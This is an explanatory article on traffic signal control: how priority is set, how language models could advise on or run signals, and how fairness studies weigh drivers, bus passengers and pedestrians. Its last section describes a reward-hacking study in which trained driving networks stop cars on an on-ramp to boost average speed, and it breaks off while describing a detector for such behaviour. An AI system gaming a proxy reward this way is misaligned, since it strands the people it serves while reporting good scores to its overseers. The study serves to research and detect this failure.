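# Generative AI in Urban Traffic Management: How It Would Set Priorities and Whether They Would Match Human Values

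## How traffic signals allocate priority and where a language model could act

Urban traffic management aims to move people and vehicles through a city's streets safely and without too much waiting. Its main instrument is the traffic signal. Two streams of traffic cannot use the same patch of road at once, so several times a minute the signal gives one stream priority for a set time while the other waits. Engineers have used clocks, detectors in the road and optimisation software to decide which stream goes first and for how long. Since 2023 researchers, and more recently some traffic agencies, have also been trying out generative AI, mostly language models, which read and write text and can recommend or choose traffic-control actions.

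Every method of signal control already contains a priority rule, which determines which road users get green first when not all can have it. The rule may be a formula, a trained model or a written instruction, and often nobody chose it as a policy. Whether a signal that uses a language model would treat people as they want depends partly on the model and partly on the existing priority rule.

### The parts of a signal plan

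A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together because they do not conflict, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight. The controller is the software or device that chooses each phase and how long it lasts. One complete run through the phases is a cycle. For example, if a four-way junction gives 31 seconds to north–south through traffic, 24 to north–south left turns, 33 to east–west through traffic and 27 to east–west left turns, its cycle lasts 115 seconds. A driver going straight north who just misses the green waits at least 84 seconds for the next one.

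Some of those seconds cannot be reallocated. The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, gives typical values. A minimum green of 10 to 15 seconds on a fast main road, or as little as 2 on a side street, protects drivers who have just begun to move and do not expect to stop again. Before a conflicting stream gets a green, the signal shows yellow for roughly 3 to 6 seconds, often followed by a short red clearance interval that lets the last vehicle leave the junction. On level ground, with traffic approaching at 30 mph and a junction 70 feet wide, the manual's formula gives 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of red clearance. Little traffic therefore moves for about five seconds at every switch. Switching less often reduces this lost time but lengthens the wait for anyone facing a red.

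Pedestrians get a walk interval, normally at least 7 seconds, and then a pedestrian clearance interval (the flashing hand) for people already crossing to finish. The length of the clearance interval is the crossing distance divided by an assumed walking speed. For an 80-foot road, that is 20 seconds at 4.0 feet per second and 27 seconds at 3.0. When the manual appeared, the federal standard in force recommended 4.0 and federal accessibility guidelines recommended 3.0. Choosing 4.0 frees seven seconds for cars but leaves slower walkers without enough time to cross, unless the yellow and red clearance make up the difference. The engineer who picks the speed is therefore weighing drivers' time against slower pedestrians' safety.

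### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, a signal repeats a preset plan, usually with different plans for different hours and days. This is cheap and reliable, and *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for writing signal plans, describes it as the strategy that traffic agencies still use most. The plan sets priority by past demand. It gives longer greens to the traffic streams that were heaviest when engineers last counted, and it cannot respond if today's traffic is different.

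Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors. A vehicle that arrives on red places a call, or request for service, and the controller skips any phase without a call. Once a phase is green, each vehicle that crosses the detector extends the green. The green ends when no vehicle has crossed for a set number of seconds, or when it reaches a maximum, timed from the first call on a conflicting phase. The 2008 manual suggests a maximum of 50 to 70 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road and 20 to 40 on a local street.

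Actuated control is more responsive, but it still favors some road users over others. In the semi-actuated version, only the side roads have detectors, and the signal stays green for the main road until it receives a request, or "call", from other traffic. Where a crossing has a push button, engineers need not make the minimum green long enough to walk across, so a pedestrian who does not press it may get no walking time. Faults also affect priority. A broken detector usually sends a continuous call, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that its phase will then run to the maximum every cycle, even if no traffic is waiting.

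Adaptive control uses prediction and optimisation to set signal timing as traffic changes. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of signal control from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual aim as dividing green time to maximise some measure, such as the number of vehicles the network handles. Someone has to write this objective down, which makes it easier to inspect, but an objective measured in vehicles per hour still counts a full bus the same as an empty van.

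### Max-pressure, with an example

The max-pressure rule is compact enough to work by hand. For each phase the controller computes a pressure:

pressure of a phase = sum, over its movements, of saturation flow × (upstream queue − turn-weighted downstream queue)

Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue would drain through the junction if the light stayed green. The upstream queue is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. The downstream queue is a weighted sum of the queues on the road they would enter, where each queue's weight is the share of arriving vehicles that will join it. The controller gives the green light to the phase with the largest pressure, then measures the queues again and recalculates the pressures.

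Suppose every movement drains at 0.5 vehicles per second. Twelve vehicles are waiting to go north. On the road ahead, 60% of arrivals go straight on, joining a queue of 10 vehicles, and 40% turn right, joining a queue of 5. The turn-weighted downstream queue is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The table gives the same figures for the other movements.

| Phase | Movement | Upstream queue | Turn-weighted downstream queue | Difference × 0.5 |
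|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | Northbound | 12 | 8 | 2.0 |
| North–south | Southbound | 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| East–west | Eastbound | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| East–west | Westbound | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |

The north–south phase has a pressure of 4.0 and the east–west phase 5.5, so east–west gets the green, although 18 vehicles are waiting north–south and only 12 east–west. This is sensible because vehicles released into a road that is already full cannot travel far, and the green would mostly move the queue from one side of the junction to the other.

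The basic max-pressure rule counts vehicles, though whether a rule should count vehicles, people or the longest wait is disputed. If one of the twelve northbound vehicles is a bus with 50 passengers, it still counts as one, and the result does not change. The formula has no queue for pedestrians. It also ignores waiting time, so a single car on a side street with its own phase, which exerts a pressure of at most 0.5, can be left waiting for as long as the busier roads keep refilling.

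### Signal priority and pre-emption

Signal priority adjusts a signal's normal timing to favour a class of vehicle, usually buses or trams. Pre-emption interrupts that timing to clear the way for an emergency vehicle or a train.

The *Traffic Operations Manual* (2025) from Caltrans, California's state transport department, describes the two common ways to give a bus priority at a signal. If the bus will arrive just after the green ends, the controller holds the green longer, perhaps by ten seconds. If the bus will arrive on red, the controller shortens the conflicting phases so that the green starts sooner. Both methods take time from other road users, usually those on the side street, although Caltrans considers the effect on them minimal in most cases.

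Pre-emption is more disruptive than priority because the controller abandons its plan and runs a predefined routine for the approaching vehicle. Chen and colleagues note that a signal typically needs several cycles to recover. The boundary between pre-emption and priority is partly convention. In a 2013 text, the NCUTCD, the committee that advises on the US standard for signs and signals, listed light rail among the usual recipients of both.

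Rules for pre-emption and priority requests rank vehicles explicitly, which is unusual in signal control. The Federal Railroad Administration advises that railway pre-emption should always outrank requests from emergency vehicles and buses. The technical standard that Caltrans follows for priority requests gives each vehicle a class and a level within that class, and lower numbers go first. For example, trains might be class 1 and buses class 5, with express buses at level 1 and local buses at level 5. Agencies can also attach conditions. Practitioners prefer to help only buses that are running late and favour the routes with the most riders, and California's signal standard limits signal priority to every other cycle.

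A semi-actuated signal favours the main road by design, which casts doubt on the same manual's remark that a junction without signal priority treats all vehicles equally. Such a junction clearly does not treat people equally. If a bus with 50 passengers and a car with one occupant get the same consideration, each passenger counts for a fiftieth as much as the driver. The Federal Transit Administration's *Signal Priority* page makes a similar case for bus priority, arguing that favouring vehicles that carry many people can increase the number of people who get through. It also describes passive priority, in which engineers time a chain of signals to the average speed of buses instead of general traffic. This favours buses without any bus requesting priority, and drivers are unlikely to notice.

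### Control learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's formula with a trained one. At each step, the software receives a description of the junction (the state), commonly the queue in each lane. It takes an action, such as choosing the next phase and its length, then receives a number rating the result (the reward). Over many simulated hours, it learns which action in each state leads to the highest total reward. The total includes later rewards because clearing one junction now may jam the next a minute later.

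The priority rule is now spread across the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly, but the reward shows what the designers asked for. In an earlier survey of 160 papers, cited by Chen and colleagues, queue length was the most common reward (30% of papers), ahead of vehicle delay (13%) and waiting time (9%). Only three papers modelled any vehicles other than private ones, and one modelled pedestrians. A controller trained on queues of identical cars in effect has a policy of ignoring pedestrians, because the simulator left them out. In 2022 the same reviewers knew of no such controller at work on a real street, so this was a flaw in prototypes, but a good average score in simulation would not reveal it.

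The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the second edition of the US federal handbook, defines "movement priority" as a relative or absolute rank that each movement may have, depending on the surroundings and on "locally desired outcomes". If an agency doesn't deliberately assign ranks, default settings and whatever its detectors pick up determine them.

### What a language model adds

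A language model can read messages about things a vehicle detector cannot report, such as a burst water main that has closed a lane or a hospital's request to keep its approach road clear until six. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025) review the research in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, and count among the models' strengths that they can combine unstructured information from many sources and produce output that staff can read. In *Integrating LLMs with ITS*, a more general survey, Mahmud, Hajmohamed and colleagues (2025) describe models that help traffic officials and first responders by scanning emergency calls, news and social media, though they write more about potential than about measured results.

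Karim and colleagues point to a related weakness, the gap between models built for language and traffic data, which are mostly numbers tied to places and times. One common remedy is to let the model plan the work and call other software, such as a simulator or a calculation module, for the arithmetic.

An instruction in ordinary language is also a loose priority rule, and better arithmetic would not make it precise. "Keep the hospital approach clear" does not specify how many seconds to give that approach, or mention the people at the crossing who will lose that time. If a language model fills in these details, it is setting priorities, even when everyone involved thinks it is following orders.

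How much that matters depends on the model's role. As an adviser to staff, it might read the hospital's request and draft a new timing plan, which an engineer then accepts, changes or rejects. As a supervisor, it changes the settings of a conventional controller, for instance by raising the maximum green on the hospital road from 40 seconds to 60, and the controller still chooses the phases within those settings. As a direct controller, it repeatedly chooses the green phase itself, as the model Traffic-R1 does. People have less time to object in each successive role, from a morning to review an adviser's draft to only seconds before a direct controller's choice takes effect.

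Early evidence on direct control was conflicting. Wang and colleagues report that LightGPT, a language model fine-tuned to give green to the most congested lanes, beat several leading reinforcement-learning controllers, but that a similar approach tested for the CityBench benchmark did far worse than max-pressure. Wang and colleagues conclude that practical signal control involves more than finding the longest queue, and that language models would be more useful in the near future as aids to engineers. Their view of how to use the models was based on those of early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones, though the point about queues applies whatever the model.

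### Chat2SPaT: a model as adviser

Their own tool, Chat2SPaT, takes the adviser's role. An engineer describes a plan in English or Chinese, often in shorthand, and the tool converts it into exact signal timings. The 115-second plan given earlier comes from one of its test cases, where it is written as a single line of abbreviations, followed by a request to let pedestrians cross the western arm in two stages.

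The language model only extracts the order of the phases, their attributes and, if stated, the cycle length from the engineer's specification. Ordinary scripts then calculate when each light changes. They use a table of conflicting movements to check that no two crossing streams have green at the same time, and they check that every walk interval lasts at least 7 seconds. The tool warns the user if either check fails.

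Wang and colleagues tested it on 306 descriptions, 26 of them deliberately invalid, with three runs for each. They counted an answer as correct only if every light had the right colour in every second of the cycle. The abstract reports an accuracy of over 94% in both languages, but with different models. GPT-4o reached 94.12% in English, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 94.55% in Chinese. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy, 91.83%, so it got about one answer in twelve wrong. The developers ran these tests themselves on a hypothetical junction, and four of the six authors work for Zhejiang Dahua Technology, a Chinese company.

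Newer models would presumably score higher, and the kinds of error are more informative than the error rate. Some models calculated unrequested durations and got them wrong. Others paired the crossing on the northern arm with northbound traffic, apparently because both involve the word "north". Northbound traffic leaves the junction over that crossing, so the plan would have sent cars and pedestrians onto it at the same time. To prevent this, the developers now have the model write "default", and a script fills in the correct pairing.

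Both automatic checks concern safety, so a plan could pass even if the model misread the engineer and gave the side road's green time to the main road. No streams would collide, and every walk interval could still be long enough. An answer key written by experts would expose this mistake in the test, but a real junction has none, so the engineer would have to notice it.

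## What a priority rule counts: vehicles, people or the longest wait

Suppose 40 cars, carrying an average of 1.2 people each, are waiting on approach A of a junction. Five similar cars and a bus carrying 50 people are waiting on approach B. Twelve pedestrians also want to cross, and they have waited longer than anyone in a vehicle. Only one of the three groups can move at a time.

| What the rule counts | Approach A | Approach B | Crossing | First green |
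|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 40 | 6 | 0 | A |
| People | 48 | 56 | 12 | B |
| Longest wait so far | shorter | shorter | longest | Pedestrians |

Each rule has merit. Counting vehicles clears the longest queue, counting people treats a bus passenger and a driver equally, and serving the longest wait ensures that nobody is forgotten. A reasonable person could hold all three values, so an instruction to follow "human values" doesn't determine a signal plan until somebody decides how much weight to give each one.

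The head count is also easy to get wrong, because an ordinary detector in the road doesn't measure how many people are in a bus or a car. If the bus had fewer than 42 people on board, or if the cars averaged more than about 1.43 people instead of 1.2, approach A would have more people as well as more vehicles.

### The same junction over a full sequence

The first green is only part of the decision, because everyone else waits while it lasts. If approach A has two lanes and approach B has one, and each lane releases a vehicle every two seconds, A needs 40 seconds to clear and B needs 12. The pedestrians need 27 seconds, 7 to set off and 20 to finish crossing an 80-foot road. Each change of phase takes another 5 seconds.

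The next table shows how much longer each group would wait for its green under four possible orders, not counting the time people have already waited. Person-delay is the waiting time summed over all 116 people. The Gini coefficient, explained below, is lower when people's waits are more equal.

| Order | Wait on A (s) | Wait on B (s) | Wait at crossing (s) | Person-delay (person-seconds) | Gini |
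|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, pedestrians | 0 | 45 | 62 | 3,264 | 0.44 |
| B, A, pedestrians | 17 | 0 | 62 | 1,560 | 0.63 |
| B, pedestrians, A | 49 | 0 | 17 | 2,556 | 0.54 |
| Pedestrians, B, A | 49 | 32 | 0 | 4,144 | 0.20 |

The other two possible orders both put B last, and neither is the best on any measure. B, A, pedestrians has the least person-delay. The bus goes first because 56 people can leave in 12 seconds, and the pedestrians, who have already waited longest, go last.

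### Four standards of fairness

In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), traffic engineers at ETH Zürich, try to measure the fairness of signal controllers in four ways, each of which they connect with a tradition in moral philosophy or economics. In the measures below, d is a vehicle's delay and n is the number of vehicles.

- Egalitarian: the Gini coefficient of delays, which is the sum of |dᵢ − dⱼ| over every ordered pair of vehicles, divided by 2n² × the average delay. It is 0 if all vehicles have the same delay and close to 1 if a few vehicles bear nearly all of it.
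- Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls: the largest single delay, max dᵢ.
- Utilitarian: total travel time, Σtᵢ, where t is the time a vehicle's whole trip takes.
- Harsanyian, after the economist John Harsanyi: the average delay, Σdᵢ / n.

Applying these standards to people at the example junction gives different best orders. The order pedestrians, B, A has the lowest Gini coefficient. It ties with B, pedestrians, A for the shortest worst wait, at 49 seconds. B, A, pedestrians has both the lowest total and the lowest average. Total and average always give the same ranking when the same people make the same trips, so the four standards amount to three in this case.

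Each measure also leaves something out. The most equal order has a low Gini coefficient because 104 of the 116 people wait for at least 32 seconds, and its person-delay is more than two and a half times the minimum. Doubling everybody's delay would leave the coefficient unchanged. The Rawlsian measure doesn't count how many people share the worst wait. Its name is also imprecise, since Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and someone who is unlucky at one red light may be well off in every other way. An average can be low even when one person waits a very long time, if many others wait only briefly.

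The instruction "be fair to everyone at the junction" would therefore leave a language model free to choose any of the last three orders.

### FairSCOSCA: adding waiting time to an adaptive controller

Riehl and colleagues wanted a change that cities could make to systems they already own. By their count, the adaptive controllers SCOOT and SCATS together run more than 60,000 junctions. The exact code of both is a trade secret, so the researchers wrote an approximation from published descriptions and called it SCOSCA. Their experiment compares SCOSCA with and without the change and doesn't test the commercial products.

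SCOSCA relies on the degree of saturation, which is the share of a green that traffic actually uses:

degree of saturation = (green time − unused green time) / green time

A 40-second green with 4 seconds unused has a saturation of 0.9. After each cycle, the controller finds the busiest lane in each phase and gives more green to the phase with the highest saturation, in proportion to the gap between the phases. Every fifth cycle, it lengthens the cycle if the busiest lane in the network has a saturation above 0.925 and shortens it if that lane is below 0.875. It also staggers the greens at neighbouring junctions to help traffic through the most congested district.

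The researchers' first modification, FairSCOSCA 1, subtracts a penalty for the waiting time that this creates elsewhere:

change in green = λ × [α × saturation gap − (1 − α) × (e^N − 1)]

N is the largest cumulative vehicle waiting time on any opposing road. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of saturation relative to waiting, and λ converts the result into seconds. The exponential makes long waits count far more than short ones. The formula only makes sense if N is on a small scale, because the saturation gap is normally below 1, while the penalty is about 0.1 at N = 0.1 and about 22,000 at N = 10.

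The formula as printed also never lets the busy phase's green fall below its current length. Drivers waiting on a side road can stop the main road from gaining more time, but they can't reduce the time it already has unless their own phase becomes the more saturated one.

FairSCOSCA 2 keeps the original rule but can cut a green short. If a vehicle reaches a red light early in the green for conflicting traffic, and would have to wait longer than a set threshold, the controller shortens that green by a fixed number of seconds and gives them to the waiting vehicle's phase. It returns the seconds in the next cycle. Each junction can do this at most once per cycle and never in two consecutive cycles. The change mainly helps drivers who have just missed a green.

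Riehl and colleagues tested the controllers in a simulation of Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen am Neckar, Germany, with five signalised junctions, 29 detectors and 11 bus lines. They calibrated the simulation to the afternoon peak of 4 March 2024 and ran each controller 20 times. They compared their two modifications with SCOSCA, max-pressure and a fixed-time plan.

| Controller | Vehicles through | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Gini | Median delay, main road (s) | Median delay, side roads (s) |
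|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOSCA | 12,135 | 127 | 878 | 0.509 | 115 | 138 |
| FairSCOSCA 1 | 12,470 | 114 | 852 | 0.499 | 98 | 129 |
| FairSCOSCA 2 | 12,191 | 129 | 808 | 0.496 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 145 | 1,247 | 0.577 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed-time | 7,462 | 325 | 2,677 | 0.641 | 318 | 338 |

FairSCOSCA 1 did better than SCOSCA on all four fairness standards, but most of the improvement was in efficiency. Average delay fell by about 10%, while the maximum delay fell by 3% and the Gini coefficient by 2%. The most delayed driver still lost more than 14 minutes. FairSCOSCA 2 had the lowest maximum delay and the lowest Gini coefficient, but average delay stayed about the same. The researchers describe its reduction in maximum delay as significant, although their table doesn't mark it as such.

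They also conclude that FairSCOSCA 1 treats side-road drivers more equally, but their figures conflict. By the medians above, the gap between main and side roads grew from 22 to 31 seconds, because main-road drivers gained more. By the averages in a separate breakdown in the same paper, the gap shrank from about 6 seconds to less than 2. But in that breakdown, FairSCOSCA 1 has average delays of 143 seconds for vehicles from the main road and 144 for those from side roads, although its reported overall average is 114. If every vehicle started on one kind of road or the other, the overall average cannot be lower than both. The claim about side roads is therefore weak until someone reconciles the numbers.

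If the medians are right, drivers from both kinds of road wait less than before, and the drivers who were already better off gain the most. More data about Esslingen would not settle whether this is an improvement, because someone who cares about the gap between the two groups would call it a step backwards, while someone who cares about the worst-off would call it progress.

None of the four measures counts people, and the study doesn't measure how long pedestrians wait. At the example junction, the measures would cover the 46 vehicles but not the 12 people on the kerb.

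### Counting every person in Melbourne

A controller needs a different objective to include those people. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), Zhang, Nassir and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train such a controller at the University of Melbourne. They also reviewed 44 papers on using reinforcement learning to control several junctions at once, and found only two that counted anyone outside a vehicle in the reward.

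The controller receives a description of the street that divides each incoming lane into cells about as long as a car. For each cell, the description records whether a vehicle is there and, if so, its speed, its acceleration and the number of people in it. It also includes the number of pedestrians waiting in each of eight zones at every junction, and which phase is currently green.

The controller plans two phases at a time. It chooses one total duration for all the junctions, from 30 to 70 seconds, and then divides that time between the two phases separately at each junction. With three junctions, there are about 4.8 million possible combinations. Zhang and colleagues use a design called action branching, which gives the neural network a separate output for each decision, so it needs only 188 scores instead of one for every combination.

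The reward is short enough to write out:

reward = −(w₁ × people in delayed vehicles + w₂ × pedestrians waiting)

A vehicle counts as delayed if it moves at less than 5 km/h. Zhang and colleagues set both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1. The total person-delay is the number of people given by the expression in brackets, summed over every second of a simulation.

They present this as a fair system because it treats every traveller equally, but in the terms used above it is a utilitarian objective. Every second of waiting has the same weight, no matter who is waiting or how long they have already waited. One pedestrian waiting five minutes counts as much as ten drivers waiting 30 seconds each.

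The researchers tested it in a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street, in the Melbourne suburb of Carlton. They ran seven traffic scenarios, six of them with pedestrians, 20 times each. The comparison included two kinds of fixed-time plan and several other reinforcement-learning controllers, among them CMRM and MAA2C.

| Scenario | Controller | Delay per person (s) | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
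|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | Human-centric | 87 | 98 | 77 |
| Off-peak | CMRM | 126 | 156 | 46 |
| Off-peak | Fixed-time, uncoordinated | 138 | 166 | 317 |
| Rush hour | Human-centric | 101 | 134 | 72 |
| Rush hour | CMRM | 143 | 238 | 57 |
| Near saturation | Human-centric | 101 | 192 | 63 |
| Near saturation | MAA2C | 103 | 218 | 42 |

The human-centric controller had the lowest total person-delay in all seven scenarios. It was also much better for pedestrians than the fixed-time plans, which the researchers had calculated from vehicle volumes alone. But in every scenario with pedestrians, their average wait was shorter under at least one of the other controllers. When the streets were almost full, MAA2C delayed each vehicle 26 seconds more than the human-centric controller did and each pedestrian 21 seconds less, while total person-delay rose by less than 3%. A city that wanted more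 people to walk might well choose MAA2C.

Zhang and colleagues call CMRM's results imbalanced because it helps pedestrians but greatly delays vehicles. This is fair if a second of waiting matters equally for everyone. They also tested their own controller with and without action branching. In the off-peak scenario, branching improved the total by cutting vehicle delay from 130 seconds to 98, but it raised pedestrians' waiting time from 51 seconds to 77. The researchers think this happened because people in vehicles far outnumbered pedestrians. A rule that counts everyone equally will tend to favour the larger group.

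The results don't list bus passengers separately, so they don't show whether counting the people on a bus shortened their journeys. The simulation had no cyclists, and it used the exact number of people in each car, which a traffic controller on a real street wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues point to methods that could supply estimates, such as automatic counts of car occupants and Bluetooth scanners for pedestrians. A scanner would presumably miss a child without a phone. At the example junction, an error of a quarter of a person per car would change which approach goes first.

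The project's funders included Kapsch TrafficCom, which sells traffic-control technology, and RACQ, an Australian motoring club. As with FairSCOSCA, the developers ran the tests themselves.

### Sharing turns and keeping a safe distance

Fairness may also conflict with safety, although the evidence comes from a more futuristic setting. In *Fair and Safe*, Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a four-way junction where every vehicle drives itself. Many times a second, a central program lets one vehicle follow its planned path, while a separate safety filter prevents collisions.

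To choose the vehicle, the program gives each one a score based on its waiting time and its recent turns. It then adjusts the score for inequality, an idea borrowed from behavioural economics, where people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, having more. The researchers set the first dislike at 1.5 and the second at 0.5. They measured the outcome with Jain's index:

Jain's index = (Σc)² / (N × Σc²)

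N is the number of vehicles and c is the number of turns each has had. If all the vehicles have had the same number of turns, the index is 1. If one of two vehicles has had nine turns and the other has had one, the index is about 0.61.

With heavy and very uneven traffic, the index rose from 0.80 under a fixed-time signal to 0.95 under the new system, and average delay fell from 7.1 seconds to 4.1. No vehicles collided, but near-misses, in which two vehicles came within 2 metres of each other, rose from 28 to 42, and the smallest gap fell from about a metre to 27 centimetres. In a similar comparison with an all-way stop, the new system had 35 near-misses and the stop signs had none. Two vehicles passed within 14 centimetres of each other under the new system. A gap that small would leave almost no room for a sensor error or late braking on a real road.

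Fairness may not have caused these near-misses. The new system also moved 45% more vehicles through the junction than the fixed-time signal did, and closer spacing is one way to do that. Shi and colleagues didn't report a test of the same system with its fairness terms switched off, which would have separated the two explanations. Their results do show that a system can share turns almost equally while bringing vehicles closer together, so a good fairness score isn't evidence of safety.

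At ordinary signals, making waits fairer may also improve safety. Riehl and colleagues note that drivers often see very long waits as unfair and that some respond by running the red light. A limit on the longest wait could therefore prevent some collisions, though the signal would have to change phase more often.

### Letting travellers set their own priority

All of these controllers treat the journeys of the people they count as equally urgent. *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?* (Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas, 2016) argues that this leaves out something important. Some people approaching a junction may be going on holiday, while another is on the way to hospital.

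They give three reasons for treating right of way as a matter of justice, even though drivers who get stuck usually feel frustrated rather than wronged. Traffic control decides between people's competing needs, on a large scale and over many years. A red light restricts freedom of movement, which is arguably a human right. Delays can also affect other rights, for instance if someone misses a job interview.

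Mladenović and colleagues list five aims for a just system: safety, sustainability, privacy, efficiency and equal access. They concentrate on the last two and propose a system for a future in which self-driving vehicles communicate with one another at junctions. Travellers would choose a priority level for each trip, and the system would use these levels to decide which vehicle goes first. They would lose credits by choosing a high level and could gain them by choosing a lower one.

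The credits are not money. Everyone starts with the same number, and the rules for spending and gaining them are the same for all. *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, a short summary in Atlas of Science by the researchers themselves, explains that they reject an auction in which vehicles bid money to go first because Bill Gates could always outbid a person with a broken leg. They hope to keep the efficiency of an auction, since people with urgent trips could still go first, without selling freedom of movement to the highest bidder.

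The scheme has an advantage over any controller that only counts, because it uses information that no detector can supply. But everyone would get the same credits, even though some people need more. Someone who has dialysis three times a week would spend them much faster than a healthy neighbour, and if extra credits were given for medical need, somebody would have to check the claims. People might also trade credits informally, or open accounts for relatives who rarely travel, and money would then buy priority after all.

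Privacy is also a concern, as Mladenović and colleagues note about sharing planned routes. A record of when someone declared a trip urgent and where they went could reveal an illness or a new job.

The most serious objection to using this system on a city street is that its priority levels apply to vehicle trips. On approach B, it isn't clear how the choices of 50 bus passengers would combine into one priority level, or whether the bus company would choose for them. The 12 pedestrians have no vehicle, so unless the designers gave them another way to spend credits, they would have less say than anyone in a car, even though the system is intended to make access more equal.

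### Who chooses the weights

Every system described so far contains numbers that settle these disputes in advance. If everyone's time counts equally, the order with the least person-delay at the example junction puts the pedestrians last. If a pedestrian's time counted three times as much as a vehicle occupant's, the best order would be B, pedestrians, A. The pedestrians would go first only if their time counted nearly nine times as much. One can argue for some extra weight because pedestrians stand in the rain and breathe the exhaust, but measuring the junction can't show whether the right number is one, three or nine.

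In all three controller studies, researchers made the choice. Zhang and colleagues gave drivers and pedestrians equal weight, and Shi and colleagues used their own values for the dislike of inequality. FairSCOSCA is the oddest case, because its weight on fairness was chosen for efficiency. That weight is effectively α, which sets how much waiting time matters compared with saturation. Riehl and colleagues chose the controller's parameters with an optimisation program that minimised average delay. They acknowledge that they optimised for efficiency alone, and suggest including fairness in future work.

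The case for letting engineers set the weights is that they understand the consequences. A council could vote for short waits for everyone on every approach, which is impossible, and some limits, such as the time a slow walker needs to cross, should not depend on a vote. But engineers have no special authority to decide whether an extra 10 seconds for pedestrians is worth lengthening a queue by five cars, and the public usually has no way of learning that they have made that decision.

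Elected officials do have that authority, and voters can remove them. But they tend to decide in general terms. A policy of "pedestrians first" is compatible with a pedestrian weight of 1.5 or 15, so an engineer or a piece of software still has to pick the number. Officials also answer to residents, while many people at a city junction may live elsewhere.

Asking the public directly would bring in road users whom officials and engineers overlook. It could also have the same problem as the head count, because in a city where most people drive, a majority may vote for longer green lights for cars. The answers would also depend on how the question is worded, since people who support bus priority in principle may feel differently after hearing that it adds 20 seconds to their own trip.

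None of the three controller studies asked road users what they wanted. Riehl and colleagues recommend surveying drivers once a system is in use. They also note that people's sense of fairness may depend on who is travelling, how and why, none of which their delay measures record. Researchers could also use a web-based experiment. *Development of Sustainable Traffic Control Principles for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Mladenović, 2014), a dissertation that preceded the credit proposal, lists such an experiment among its topics, alongside priority levels.

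A sensible arrangement would have engineers set the safety minimums and then show what different weights do, using a table of waits like the one for the example junction. Elected officials would then choose among the options in public, after hearing from people who walk, cycle, drive and take the bus. They would probably find it easier to agree on a limit than on a weight, because most people can judge whether 90 seconds is too long to stand at a kerb, but few have an opinion on whether w₂ should be 3. In the off-peak Melbourne simulation, a 90-second limit would have ruled out both fixed-time plans, because pedestrians waited more than five minutes on average under each.

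## The blocked on-ramp: when the measured goal departs from the intended one

Even if everyone agreed on the right goal for a junction, a trained controller might not pursue it. Reinforcement learning trains the controller to maximise a numerical reward, and designers often base that reward on a proxy, something easier to measure than the goal itself. If the proxy leaves out or distorts part of the goal, the reward is misspecified. Reward hacking occurs when the controller learns behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the real goal.

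*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example from simulated traffic. The work predates the first attempts to run traffic signals with language models, and the neural networks it trained could only drive.

### The experiment

The simulation has a motorway and an on-ramp. Most vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each vehicle it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets how hard each of its vehicles accelerates or brakes.

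The intended goal was a short average commute with gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced the average commute with the average speed of all vehicles. This looks harmless, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the proxy and then scored them on the intended goal. The smaller networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there, so the people inside never arrived. Average speed still went up, because motorway traffic greatly outnumbered the traffic on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars.

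Above a certain network size, the proxy score suddenly jumped and the true score collapsed, which the researchers call a phase transition. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. The true score also fell in another traffic test, in which the researchers kept the size fixed but let the network set its acceleration more precisely. The proxy score stayed about the same in that test.

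Pan and colleagues tried nine bad proxies in four simulations, and five led to a worse true score. In traffic, setting too small a penalty for harsh acceleration did not worsen the true score, but measuring speed only near the merge did. They compare that mistake to monitoring speeds only on a city's highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

### Why blocking the ramp scores better

Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and an eleventh is on the ramp. If the eleventh stops and the others drive at 30 metres per second, the average speed is (10 × 30 + 0) / 11 = 27.3 m/s. If it merges smoothly and all eleven drive at 24 m/s, the average is 24 m/s, so blocking the ramp gets the higher score.

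Comparing journey times leads to a different conclusion. Each car takes 25 seconds to travel a 600-metre stretch when traffic merges smoothly. When the ramp is blocked, ten cars take 20 seconds each, and the eleventh takes 20 seconds plus however long it is stuck.

| Time stuck on the ramp | Average speed during the wait (m/s) | Average journey (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 27.3 | 25 |
| 5 minutes | 27.3 | 47 |
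| 1 hour | 27.3 | 347 |

A stopped car's speed is already zero, so keeping it stopped can't lower the average speed any further, but its journey time can grow without limit. With these speeds, blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging whenever moving cars outnumber stopped ones by more than four to one. A long enough queue on the ramp would therefore reverse the result, but this would never happen on a quiet ramp beside a busy motorway.

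### Could software have caught it?

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could flag the bad networks without seeing their true scores. They gave it one trusted network for comparison, a tiny one with a single layer of four units. One of the researchers labelled the other networks acceptable or problematic by their true scores and excluded the unclear cases. That left 23 networks, 7 of them problematic.

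At regular intervals, the detector measured how far a network's likely actions differed from those of the trusted network in the same situation. Two versions averaged this distance over the run, using different formulas. A third subtracted the smallest distance from the largest.

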